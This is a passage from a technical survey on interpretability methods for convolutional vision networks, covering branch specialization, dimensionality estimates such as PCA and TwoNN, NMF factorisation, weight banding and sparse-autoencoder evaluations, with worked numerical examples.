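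Filter size, rather than branching, could cause this pattern, because a 5×5 window may suit curves better than a 3×3 one. However, *Branch Specialization* reports that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar detectors, yet the 5×5 branch has no curve detectors in mixed3a and no colour detectors in mixed3b. Filter size alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Training branches with equal filter sizes is a better test, and AlexNet's two halves already provide one for early layers.

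The article suggests that branches reveal a division that also exists in ordinary layers. To test this, it applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between InceptionV1's first two full-width convolutions, which have no branches. The main pattern separates colour channels from black-and-white ones, and the next seems to separate channels by spatial frequency. This supports the suggestion for the first layers but provides little evidence about layers with hundreds of channels. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, describe earlier observations of branch specialization as qualitative.

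In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for specialisation in layers mixed4a to 4e. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. The 5×5 branches seemed to specialise in animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b and 4c, and in particular kinds of animal in mixed4d and 4e.

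The evidence is mostly examples, and its main number is hard to interpret without a baseline. For one animal direction in mixed4c, about 40% of the "total norm" lay in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If that percentage is a ratio of ordinary vector lengths, a direction spread evenly over all channels would already reach √(64/512), or 35%. If it is a share of squared weights, an even spread would give only 12.5%, so 40% would be much stronger evidence that the direction is concentrated in that branch.

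### Modules that aren't made of whole channels

Much recent work on modularity concerns other architectures or defines modules differently. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) studies task-specific modules in fully connected networks and a small transformer. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides a layer into blocks and trains the network to use one block per image, without restricting the weights. Such blocks can specialise in different images even if the weight graph has no clusters.

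A more basic objection is that modules may not consist of whole channels. Suppose one channel computes *s* + *t* and another computes *s* − *t*, where *s* depends on an image's content and *t* on its style. Both channels carry both signals, so no grouping of channels separates *s* from *t*. But half the sum of the two channels is *s* and half their difference is *t*, so a researcher can remove either signal by removing one direction in the space of channel activations.

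*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports this kind of separation in vision models, language models and recurrent networks. In the vision models, ablating different subspaces (sets of directions) affected content and style separately, even though the two relied on overlapping neurons. A layer with a high n-cut may therefore still contain separate computations, in combinations of channels that the weight graph can't represent.

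## How many independent dimensions does a layer use?

A layer with 512 channels produces 512 numbers at every position, but some of these numbers may be predictable from the others. If one channel always equals the sum of two others, the three channels carry only two independent signals. Similarly, if ten channels all detect snouts and their activations rise and fall together, they carry little more information than one channel.

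The architecture can also make channels depend on each other. In the first stage of ResNet-50, the last convolution in each block computes 256 channels as weighted sums of the same 64 channels. Before the block adds its input and applies the ReLU, the 256 channels can therefore vary along at most 64 independent dimensions. Researchers analyse a trained layer's activations to find out how many of the possible dimensions it uses.

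### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the channels with new, mutually perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. It starts by centring the activation matrix, which means subtracting each channel's mean from its column. If *X* is the centred matrix, with *N* rows, the covariance matrix *S* and its eigenvectors are

$$S=\frac1N X^\top X,\qquad S\,v_k=\lambda_k v_k$$

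The diagonal entries of *S* are the variances of the channels, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of channels. Each eigenvector $v_k$ of *S* is a direction, called a principal component, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the activations along that direction. Dividing $\lambda_k$ by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the component's share of the total variance.

Suppose two channels take the values (0, 0), (4, 4), (1, 3) and (3, 1) at four positions. Both means are 2, so the centred rows are (−2, −2), (2, 2), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each channel has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. The first principal component, along which both channels rise together, has an eigenvalue of 4. The second, which is the difference between the channels, has an eigenvalue of 1. The first component therefore explains 80% of the variance.

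Without centring, the eigenvalues would be 12 and 1, and the first component would seem to account for 92% of the variance. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so uncentred PCA tends to give a large first component that mostly describes the average activation.

### One set of eigenvalues, several dimensions

Eigenvalues rarely drop to zero at a clear point, so the analyst needs a rule for counting them. A common rule counts the components needed to explain 90% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio:

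$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is *D*. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count, because adding a tiny eigenvalue hardly changes it but raises the matrix's rank (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) by one.

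Suppose a layer has seven non-zero eigenvalues: 10, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their sum is 20 and the sum of their squares is 130, so the participation ratio is 20²/130, or about 3.1. But explaining 90% of the variance takes five components, because the five largest eigenvalues sum to 18, which is 90% of 20.

| Definition | Dimension |
|---|---|
| Components for 80% of the variance | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 3.1 |
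| Exponential of the entropy of the variance shares | 4.2 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 5 |
| Components for 95% of the variance | 6 |
| Rank | 7 |

Each of these answers is correct under its own definition of dimension. The participation ratio mostly reflects the largest eigenvalues, while the rank counts a direction with almost no variance the same as the first component. A statement that a layer "has 40 dimensions" therefore means little without the definition used.

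### When the data are curved

All of these definitions count straight directions, so they can greatly overstate how many quantities vary. Suppose twelve channels detect lines at orientations 15 degrees apart, and each responds only within its own 15-degree range. As a line rotates, the channels' activations rise and fall in turn. PCA finds twelve components with non-zero variance, eleven of which have equal variance, even though the line's angle alone determines all twelve activations.

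The intrinsic dimension, here one, is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the data without losing much information. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives another example, a sphere, which sits in three dimensions but needs only two coordinates. PCA gives the correct intrinsic dimension only if the data lie on a flat surface.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with TwoNN, a method based on nearest neighbours:

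1. Represent each image by its activations in the layer.
2. Measure the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$.
3. Calculate the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ for each image.
4. Find the dimension *d* that best explains the ratios.

The ratios depend on the dimension because the volume within a distance *r* grows as $r^d$. In high dimensions, most of that volume lies near the edge, so the two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away. If the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour, then

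$$P(\mu>x)=x^{-d},\qquad \hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i\ln\mu_i}$$

where $\hat d$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate from *N* images. On a line, the second neighbour is more than 10% further away than the first for 91% of points. In 20 dimensions, this is true for only 15%. Four images with ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.30 would give an estimate of 4/0.426 = 9.4, though a reliable estimate needs far more images.

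### How the estimates change with depth

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They took 500 images from each of the seven largest categories and averaged the estimates over the categories. They flattened each image's activations into one vector, keeping every channel at every position.

In the VGG networks and ResNets, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 at about 20% to 40% of the network's depth. It then fell towards the output, where it was often around ten. AlexNet showed a smaller rise. These estimates are far smaller than the length of the rows, which can exceed 100,000.

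Dimension estimates for the last hidden layer, based on about 2,000 images from all categories, ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to 25 in AlexNet. Networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors on test images (correlation 0.94). However, the 14 networks come from only three families and differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension improves accuracy. In AlexNet and the VGG networks, the last hidden layer is fully connected, so only the ResNet estimates describe convolutional channels directly.

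In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, PCA needed about 200 components to explain 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated about 18 dimensions. To check whether bias in TwoNN explained the difference, Ansuini and colleagues generated random data with the same covariance matrix but no curvature. TwoNN's estimate for these data was far higher and kept rising with the number of points, whereas its estimate for the real activations was stable. This is good evidence that the activations lie on a curved surface.

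Training also affected the two measures differently. The PCA count changed with depth in a similar way in trained and untrained versions of VGG-16, but the TwoNN estimate rose and fell in the trained network and was nearly flat in the untrained one. However, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a decrease with depth in an untrained ResNet-152, from 45 to 18 after the first convolution.

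### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rise in the early layers can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Convolution, ReLU, pooling and batch normalisation are all Lipschitz, meaning each can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed factor. A Lipschitz function can't turn a curve into a surface, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer also analysed each ImageNet class separately, and the estimates for ResNet-34 still rose, so mixing classes doesn't explain the conflict between the estimates and the theory.

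A layer can raise the estimated dimension by stretching the data, without changing the true dimension. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered over a two-dimensional strip 100 units long and 0.01 wide. Neighbours are typically about 0.1 apart along the strip, so the width hardly affects the distances, and TwoNN gives a dimension close to 1. If a layer multiplies the width by 10,000, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2.

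Ansuini and colleagues found the same effect in a small network trained on handwritten digits. They brightened all the pixels of each image by the same random amount. This gives the images another way to vary, so it can't lower their true dimension, yet the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to 3. In the network trained on these images, the estimate rose in the early layers before falling, as it does in large networks. With the original digits, there was no initial rise. They suggest that early layers remove strong but irrelevant variation, such as differences in brightness.

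The theorem and this explanation are compatible. The theorem concerns the dimension at infinitely small distances, which we can't measure from a few thousand images. At the distances between real images, only variation large enough to affect the neighbours matters. A rising profile probably means that a layer spreads variation more evenly over its directions, and calling this new dimensions is misleading.

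Schulte and Rügamer support a similar reading by comparing the estimates with the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when many directions have similar variance. The estimates and the entropy changed in similar ways across the layers of language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. This is somewhat surprising, since the PCA count did not separate trained from untrained VGG-16 networks. But counting the components needed to reach 90% of the variance summarises the eigenvalues differently from entropy. Computing both measures on the same trained and untrained networks would show whether that explains the different results.

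Recent measurements confirm the shape of the profile but make the height of its peak less certain. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) found that estimates from three estimators rise and fall similarly through the layers of four pretrained convolutional networks. One of these estimators simulates points in balls of many candidate dimensions and selects the dimension whose neighbour distances and angles best match the data. Requiring the average angle to match as well lowered this estimator's peak estimates by 100 to 214 dimensions.

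The gap may arise because some images produce stronger activations overall than others. In simulated data with a true dimension of 70 and strongly varying amplitudes, another pair of estimators that differed only in this requirement estimated 22.8 dimensions with it and 66.7 without it. The true dimension of a real layer is unknown, so the choice between the two versions is harder to check.

### Do channels duplicate each other?

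A low dimension doesn't show which channels are redundant. In *Channel Redundancy and Overlap in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Wise NNK Graphs*, Bonet, Ortega and colleagues (2021) study redundancy by checking whether images that produce similar activations in one channel also do so in another.

For each channel separately, one method compares the activation maps of different images and links every image to a few neighbours. It skips any image that lies behind a closer neighbour in roughly the same direction. For example, if one neighbour is 1 unit to the right of an image, another image 2 units to the right gets no link, but one 1.5 units above does. The number of neighbours therefore roughly indicates how many directions the data vary in locally.

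Two channels overlap when they link an image to the same neighbours. If one channel selects images A, B, C and D and another selects C, D, E and F, they share two neighbours out of an average of four, an overlap of 0.5. Bonet and colleagues prove that a neighbour selected by both channels is also a neighbour when the channels are combined, provided it is among the candidates considered. They can therefore study overlap with one graph per channel instead of one for every combination.

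They trained a network with six convolutional layers of 16 channels on CIFAR-10 and built the graphs from 1,000 training images. Overlap was high in the early layers and lowest in the last convolutional layer. More dropout led to less overlap in the layers between the first and the last.

In the last convolutional layer, by contrast, more overlap was associated with lower test error across networks trained with different dropout rates. Bonet and colleagues call the correlation strong and interpret high overlap as a sign of low intrinsic dimension, which would agree with the result for the last hidden layers of larger networks.

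This interpretation is plausible for comparing the same layer across networks, but it doesn't work well for comparing different layers. Overlap is lowest in the last convolutional layer, yet Ansuini and colleagues found the dimension falling there, so less overlap doesn't always mean a higher dimension. The layer's dimension also depends on the dimension of each channel's own activation map, which can change with depth, especially when pooling shrinks the map. Dropout may also affect overlap and accuracy independently. The experiment used only 16 channels per layer, so it doesn't show how much redundancy there is in layers with hundreds.

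Most of the overlap in the last layer of the most accurate network came from a few channels, while others were nearly independent. An average over all pairs of channels can therefore hide a small group of near-duplicates. Even near-duplicates may have different uses, like the VGG-16 channels for buttons and keys, so an engineer should test the effect of removing them before treating them as redundant.

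### Sample size, scale and pooling

A small sample lowers the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues derive an approximation for a matrix with *P* rows and *Q* columns, both drawn at random from a much larger matrix:

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

The formula assumes that the rows have similar lengths, as do the columns, and that all three quantities are large. In an artificial network the analyst can record every channel, so the 1/*Q* term should not matter. For a true value of 100, the estimate would be about 67 with 200 independent images and about 95 with 2,000. Chun and colleagues propose a correction that leaves out products in which the same row appears more than once, because these cause the bias. It worked well on synthetic data, brain recordings and a language model, but they did not test it on convolutional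 networks.

TwoNN is also unreliable in high dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues treat estimates above about 20 as lower bounds, including those at the peaks of their profiles. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also found that TwoNN underestimated the known dimension of synthetic data. Schulte and Rügamer show that the error grows drastically with the true dimension. In a simulation by Chun and colleagues, noise instead made TwoNN considerably overestimate the dimension.

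Using one row per position also causes a problem for TwoNN, because a position's nearest neighbour will often be an adjacent position in the same image. The analyst should again draw only one random position from each image.

Like the n-cut, the participation ratio depends on each channel's arbitrary scale. Ten independent channels with a variance of 1 have a participation ratio of 10. Multiplying one of them by 10 raises its variance to 100 and lowers the participation ratio to 1.2. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation removes this dependence, but also gives a nearly dead channel as much weight as any other.

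Pooling over positions can change the result even more. Suppose every image contains one snout, and a channel takes the value 5 at the snout's position and 0 at the other 195. The channel's mean is the same for every image, so the pooled data have no variance and a dimension of zero. If the analyst instead treats all 196 positions as separate variables, and the snout is equally likely to appear at each, PCA finds 195 equal components, even though only the snout's row and column vary between images.

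### Small variance can matter

PCA orders directions by variance, which doesn't measure their effect on the output. In the experiment with added brightness, the network still classified about 98% of the digits correctly. If the original pixel values range from 0 to 1, brightness accounts for more than 99.9% of the variance in the modified images. A single component would then explain nearly all the variance while leaving out almost everything that identifies the digit.

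The same can happen in a hidden layer as well as in the input. The rarely active snake channel from the earlier example has a variance of only 0.013 if it takes the value 5 when active. If most other channels have a variance near 1, keeping 90% or even 99% of the variance could discard its signal. To test whether the discarded directions matter, the analyst can set them to their average values, run the rest of the network and compare the accuracy for each class before and after the change.

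### Dimensions are not features

The dimension of a layer's data can be much lower than the number of things the layer represents. Ansuini and colleagues note that $d$ dimensions can distinguish $N_c\le 2^{d}$ categories if each dimension carries a yes-or-no signal. Ten dimensions are therefore enough for 1,024 categories, which is consistent with the estimates of around ten at the output of networks trained on 1,000 classes. A layer can also have more linear components than things it represents, as in the twelve orientation channels, where one changing angle produces twelve.

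In the earlier toy example of superposition, a terrier gives the activations (1, 0), a poodle (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). If the three subjects are equally common and never appear together, the eigenvalues are 1/3 and 1/9, and the participation ratio is 1.6. The first principal component contrasts terriers with poodles, and the second separates cars from both breeds. Neither PCA nor the participation ratio reveals that there are three subjects.

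PCA returns no more components than there are channels, so it can't be used to count the features in a layer that represents more features than it has channels. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this limit because its dictionary can contain more directions than there are channels.

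## Do factors or learned dictionaries describe a layer better than its channels?

PCA allows both positive and negative weights in each direction, so a component often contrasts two subjects instead of representing one. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders also describe a layer with new directions, but they add constraints that researchers hope will make each direction easier to interpret. Researchers still disagree about whether these directions are clearer than the original channels.

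### Splitting an image into a few parts

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies NMF to one image at a time. It flattens the layer's activations into a matrix *A* with one row per position and one column per channel, then looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

$$\min_{W\ge 0,\;H\ge 0}\;\lVert A-WH\rVert^2$$

Each row of *H* is a group of channels, with a weight for every channel. The matching column of *W* is a spatial map of that group's strength at every position. For a layer with 512 channels and 196 positions, six factors take 196 × 6 + 6 × 512 = 4,248 numbers, compared with 100,352 activations.

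Suppose a layer has three channels and an image has four positions. The last two columns of the table show the maps that NMF finds with two factors.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Ear map | Wheel map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ear group has channel weights (2, 1, 0) and the wheel group has (0, 1, 2). At position 4, the two groups add up to (2, 2, 2), which matches the activations exactly. Channel 2 belongs to both groups, so NMF has divided a polysemantic channel's response between its two subjects, which clustering whole channels can't do.

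The constraint suits activations after a ReLU, which are never negative, and it prevents the parts from cancelling each other. PCA has no such constraint, and its first component for the same table has weights of about −0.46, 0.21 and 0.87, which describes wheels minus ears. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that groups from NMF seem more independent and meaningful than groups without the constraint, although they reconstruct the activations less efficiently. This is the researchers' experience with InceptionV1, and they give no measurement to support it.

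An analyst can factorise attributions or gradients as well as activations. Factors of the activations summarise what the layer detected, factors of the attributions summarise what contributed to the output, and factors of the gradients summarise what would change the output.

The article calculates new groups for every image and warns against reusing them on another, so the first factor of one photograph need not correspond to the first factor of the next. Stacking the positions of many images into one matrix would give shared groups, but it would require many more factors. The factorization could also miss rare subjects, because leaving them out adds little to the squared error.

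### The number of factors and the starting point

The analyst has to choose the number of factors, called the rank, and changing it can change every factor. With one factor, the best channel weights for the table are in the proportions 0.42 to 0.71 to 1, a blend of ear and wheel. Adding a second factor replaces this blend with separate factors for ear and wheel. In PCA, by contrast, adding a second component leaves the first unchanged.

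Three factors fit the table exactly, but the algorithm might split the ear group into two copies. Adding a factor never raises the error of the best fit, so a low error can't show that the factors are meaningful.

The result can also depend on the starting values. NMF programs usually begin with random non-negative numbers, then alternate between improving *W* with *H* fixed and improving *H* with *W* fixed. This can end in a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists.

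NMF may also have several equally good solutions. Suppose an image has only two positions, with activations (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The ear and wheel groups reproduce both exactly, in the proportions 2 to 1 and 1 to 2. But two groups with weights (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) do too, and each of these mixes ears and wheels. The table of four positions rules out such mixed groups because it includes pure ears, pure wheels and a channel exclusive to each. Real images might not contain such clear evidence, so an analyst should run NMF from several starting points and keep only the groups that recur.

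### Factorising the weights

*Visualizing Weights* applies the same idea to filters. Weights can be negative, so it often uses one-sided NMF, which requires only one of the two matrices to be non-negative. Reducing the input channels to a few factors can show how a family of filters works.

The best example of a useful factorisation involves the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and a smooth area on the other. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" factorised the weights that connect six of these detectors to layer conv2d2, which has 192 channels. Inspecting every connection would mean looking at 6 × 192 = 1,152 kernel slices. Two factors, one for high frequencies and one for low, reduce these to two lists of channel weights and 12 small grids, which show where each detector responds to each kind of texture.

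Each factor combines several channels. The five largest weights in the high-frequency factor range from 0.93 to 0.55, and those in the low-frequency factor from 0.44 to 0.34. The article says that the two factors explain much about these detectors but doesn't give the percentage of variation they account for.

The article also raises three objections to working with factors:

- A factor can be polysemantic itself. For a boundary detector that responds to texture on either side, basic NMF puts the high-to-low and low-to-high frequency detectors into one factor, which hides the distinction that makes the circuit work.
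- Factors don't line up with the activation function. If two channels have values of 3 and −2 before ReLU, a factor that adds them has the value 1. After ReLU the channels are 3 and 0, and the factor is 3.
- Each filter gets its own factors, so an analyst can't easily combine the results into an account of the whole network without converting them back to channels.

The first and third objections also apply to factors of activations. The second is less serious when factors describe only the inputs to a filter, because a filter adds up its inputs before applying its own ReLU. It becomes an obstacle when an analyst tries to follow a factor through several layers.

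### Weight banding

The horizontal stripes that NMF reveals in InceptionV1's layer mixed5b also appear in the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021, *Weight Banding*). The weights in these layers change with vertical position but hardly at all with horizontal position.

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has no stripes. It feeds directly into a fully connected layer, which can give each position its own weights. Many later networks instead use global average pooling, which replaces each activation map with its mean, discarding position. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the stripes preserve some information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise discard.

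They tested this with a simplified network of six groups of convolutions. Training it on images turned by 90 degrees produced vertical stripes, so the pattern comes from the photographs, not a programming error. Removing the global pooling eliminated the stripes, but it also gave the final layer 49 times as many weights and made the network overfit. When they averaged only along each row, which preserves height, the stripes disappeared from the last layer but appeared in the layer before it. This surprised them, and their hypothesis doesn't obviously predict it.

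The rotation had the expected effect in retrained versions of InceptionV1, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in the first two but not in VGG-19, so pooling seems to be a cause of banding, but probably not the only one. NMF made the pattern visible, and retraining the networks provided the evidence about its cause.

### Factors on a chessboard

NMF can also be applied to networks that don't process photographs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) applies it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's convolutional network processes the board as an eight-by-eight grid, so each factor's spatial map has one value per square of the board.

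The study first used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations trained to predict a chosen concept, and found that they could predict many human chess concepts. It then used NMF to examine the activations without choosing a concept in advance, and put the factorisations online.

Probes can succeed even when the factors aren't recognisable. A probe can find a concept spread thinly over hundreds of channels because labelled examples guide it, whereas NMF represents a concept separately only if that helps to reconstruct the activations. A factor that no chess player recognises might still describe something the network uses. However, proposed labels are easier to test in chess than in photographs, because a program can calculate exactly which squares a bishop attacks. An analyst who thinks a factor shows bishop attacks can check this on thousands of boards without human labelling.

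### Dictionaries larger than the layer

Researchers usually choose far fewer NMF factors than there are channels. If the superposition hypothesis is right, they need more directions than channels, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can provide them. It takes the activations *x* at one position, converts them into a longer list *z*, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from that list:

$$z=\max\big(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

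$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The *b* terms are learned constants. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the space of channels, usually called a feature, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Training fits the two matrices and the constants to millions of activations.

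Halving every $z_i$ and doubling every direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers fix the lengths of the directions or include them in the penalty. The penalty also shrinks features that should be active. For example, if a single feature of strength 5 would give a perfect reconstruction and λ is 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5. A Top-K SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest features.

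| | PCA | NMF | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | At most the number of channels | Usually far fewer than the channels | Usually more than the channels |
| Weights within a direction | Either sign, perpendicular directions | Never negative | Either sign, directions may overlap |
| Strengths of the directions | Either sign, mostly non-zero | Never negative | Never negative, mostly zero |
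| Applying it to a new image | Project onto the directions | Solve for a new map | Run the encoder |

In the earlier toy example of superposition, a terrier gives the activations (1, 0), a poodle (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). NMF with two factors reproduces all three perfectly but describes a car as a terrier plus a poodle. An SAE can add a third direction of length 1, (0.71, 0.71), for cars. This reduces the total feature strength for a car from 2 to 1.41, so the penalty is lower with the separate direction. An encoder can calculate the terrier, poodle and car features as max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁) and 1.41 × max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1).

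### New curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many directions as its layer or branch had channels. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions show plain background and have small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Each SAE processed about 5 billion activations during training.

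Gorton judged the features partly by looking at images sampled from ten equal intervals between zero and each feature's maximum activation, so the images also showed moderate responses. One feature in layer conv2d1 responds to a brightness gradient. The channel that contributes most to it, number 44, seems polysemantic. The SAE splits that channel into features for brightness gradients in several orientations, colour contrasts and more complex line patterns.

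The best evidence comes from curve detectors. Researchers had already measured how InceptionV1's channels respond to artificial curves of known orientation and radius, and had found that some orientations had no dedicated channel. Gorton measured how SAE features respond to the same kind of curves. Some features closely matched the known channels, while others responded to orientations that lacked one. This test is much stronger evidence than a page of example images because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a photograph.

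Channel 359 of layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE divided it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the feature for both orientations fell, while the maximum activations of the single-orientation features rose. This supports the suspicion but also shows that the features depend on a setting the analyst chooses.

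Gorton's original SAEs for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch, because each feature seemed likely to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. But in a later SAE for the whole layer, features were spread across branches. Even the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch, many of them curve detectors, had only about 80% of their positive weight there. The curve detectors from the smaller SAEs remain valid, but those SAEs would have missed other features that span several branches. Bozoukov, who applied SAEs to later layers of InceptionV1, likewise calls for automated interpretation to get beyond individual examples.

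Gorton describes these results as examples and doesn't claim to have tested them systematically. The study also includes no ablations, so it doesn't show that later layers use the new features. The sparsity penalty could also explain the new curve detectors. If a curve halfway between the preferred orientations of two channels activates both at 1, the penalty is lower when the curve has its own direction, for the same reason as with cars. The SAE might therefore create a new "detector" for any orientation that is common enough, even if the network's responses just vary smoothly with orientation.

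### Are the features clearer than the channels?

Zimmermann and colleagues compared original layers with two kinds of SAE using the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS), their automatic estimate of how well example images let a person predict extreme responses. They found no systematic difference. The comparison, which they call a first exploratory analysis, is the most direct test of the claim that an SAE's typical feature is clearer than a typical channel, and it doesn't support that claim.

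It is compatible with Gorton's results, however. Average scores for whole networks are already high, which leaves limited room for improvement. The score also comes from the most extreme images, so a feature that is cleaner at moderate activations might score no higher. If a dictionary had eight times as many directions as the layer had channels, an equal average score would mean that it contained many more clear directions, though some could be near-duplicates, which the average wouldn't reveal.

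An average also doesn't show whether the SAE found the right concepts. To test that, researchers need labels or known changes to the images.

### Testing against human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE features with human labels for images of birds and everyday scenes. The SAEs described whole-image outputs of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, and had between 128 and 4,096 features.

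The method treats each feature as either on or off and measures its match to a label with the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the active images have the label, and how many of the labelled images are active. SAEs often split one concept over several features, so the method builds small groups:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the label.
2. Set aside the labelled images that this feature already covers.
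3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining ones, and count the group as active if any member is active.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the F1 score, or when the group reaches its maximum size.

Suppose the first four of ten images show a striped belly. One feature is active on images 1 and 2, and another on images 3, 4 and 5. Their F1 scores for detecting the striped belly are 0.67 and 0.57, but counting an image when either feature is active raises the score to 0.89.

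A larger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE with random weights. They also test whether features respond to the concept itself by using an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checking whether the matched features switch on or off as expected. If the features for the added attribute switch on in 40% of pairs and those for the removed attribute switch off in 30%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.7.

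The random baselines show that a good score on some common measures is little evidence that an SAE has learned anything. One monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are, hardly changed when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations. A measure of how well the SAE preserves which images are neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Matching scores, however, fell clearly in both controls, and the editing score dropped to almost zero.

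More features didn't reliably help. With CLIP and the bird images, the adjusted matching score was highest at 256 features for one type of SAE and at 512 for another. This CLIP model's outputs have at least 768 entries, so both dictionaries were smaller than the representation they described. For Top-K SAEs, matching improved up to 2,048 features, but the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, one type improved on both tests up to 2,048 features. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, which seems a reasonable starting point but isn't a universal rule.

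None of the SAEs matched the labels nearly as well as linear probes trained on the same outputs. The transformers' outputs therefore contained information about the labeled concepts, but the SAEs didn't isolate all of it. Like Network Dissection, though, this test gives no credit for features that detect something outside the list of labels.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used written explanations instead of fixed labels. They trained SAEs on image patches from three transformers: DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP. For each feature they examined, one model described the patches in words, and a language model used these descriptions to guess what activates the feature. The language model then predicted the feature's activations on new images. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and true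 activations.

Across 27 combinations of SAE, transformer and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance in the activations. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee explainable features. The usual measures of SAE quality mostly did not correlate with this score or with each other as expected.

The low scores could partly reflect the method, because converting patches into short descriptions discards visual detail and might omit the property a feature detects. The descriptions do carry relevant information, since randomly shuffling them reduced the average score in one setting from 0.35 to about zero. In a user study with 16 people, the automatic scores correlated at 0.62 with human ones, but the study used only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

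These studies make it harder to accept an SAE feature as meaningful just because its images look consistent. They don't settle whether features are clearer than channels, because both mainly compare different SAEs and controls, rather than comparing SAEs with the transformers' original units. The results also come from transformers and, in the study by Klotz and colleagues, from whole-image outputs. Convolutional layers might behave differently, so the same tests need repeating on them.

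### When a concept is a curve

Channels and SAE features both assign a concept to a direction, which works poorly for something that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways an SAE can represent a curved surface of activations. A small, fixed group of features can span the whole surface, or many features can each cover one piece of it. In synthetic data and a language model, SAEs often produced an inefficient mixture of the two. This could explain why two training runs give different features, since the same surface can be divided into pieces in many ways. But this evidence doesn't come from a vision network.

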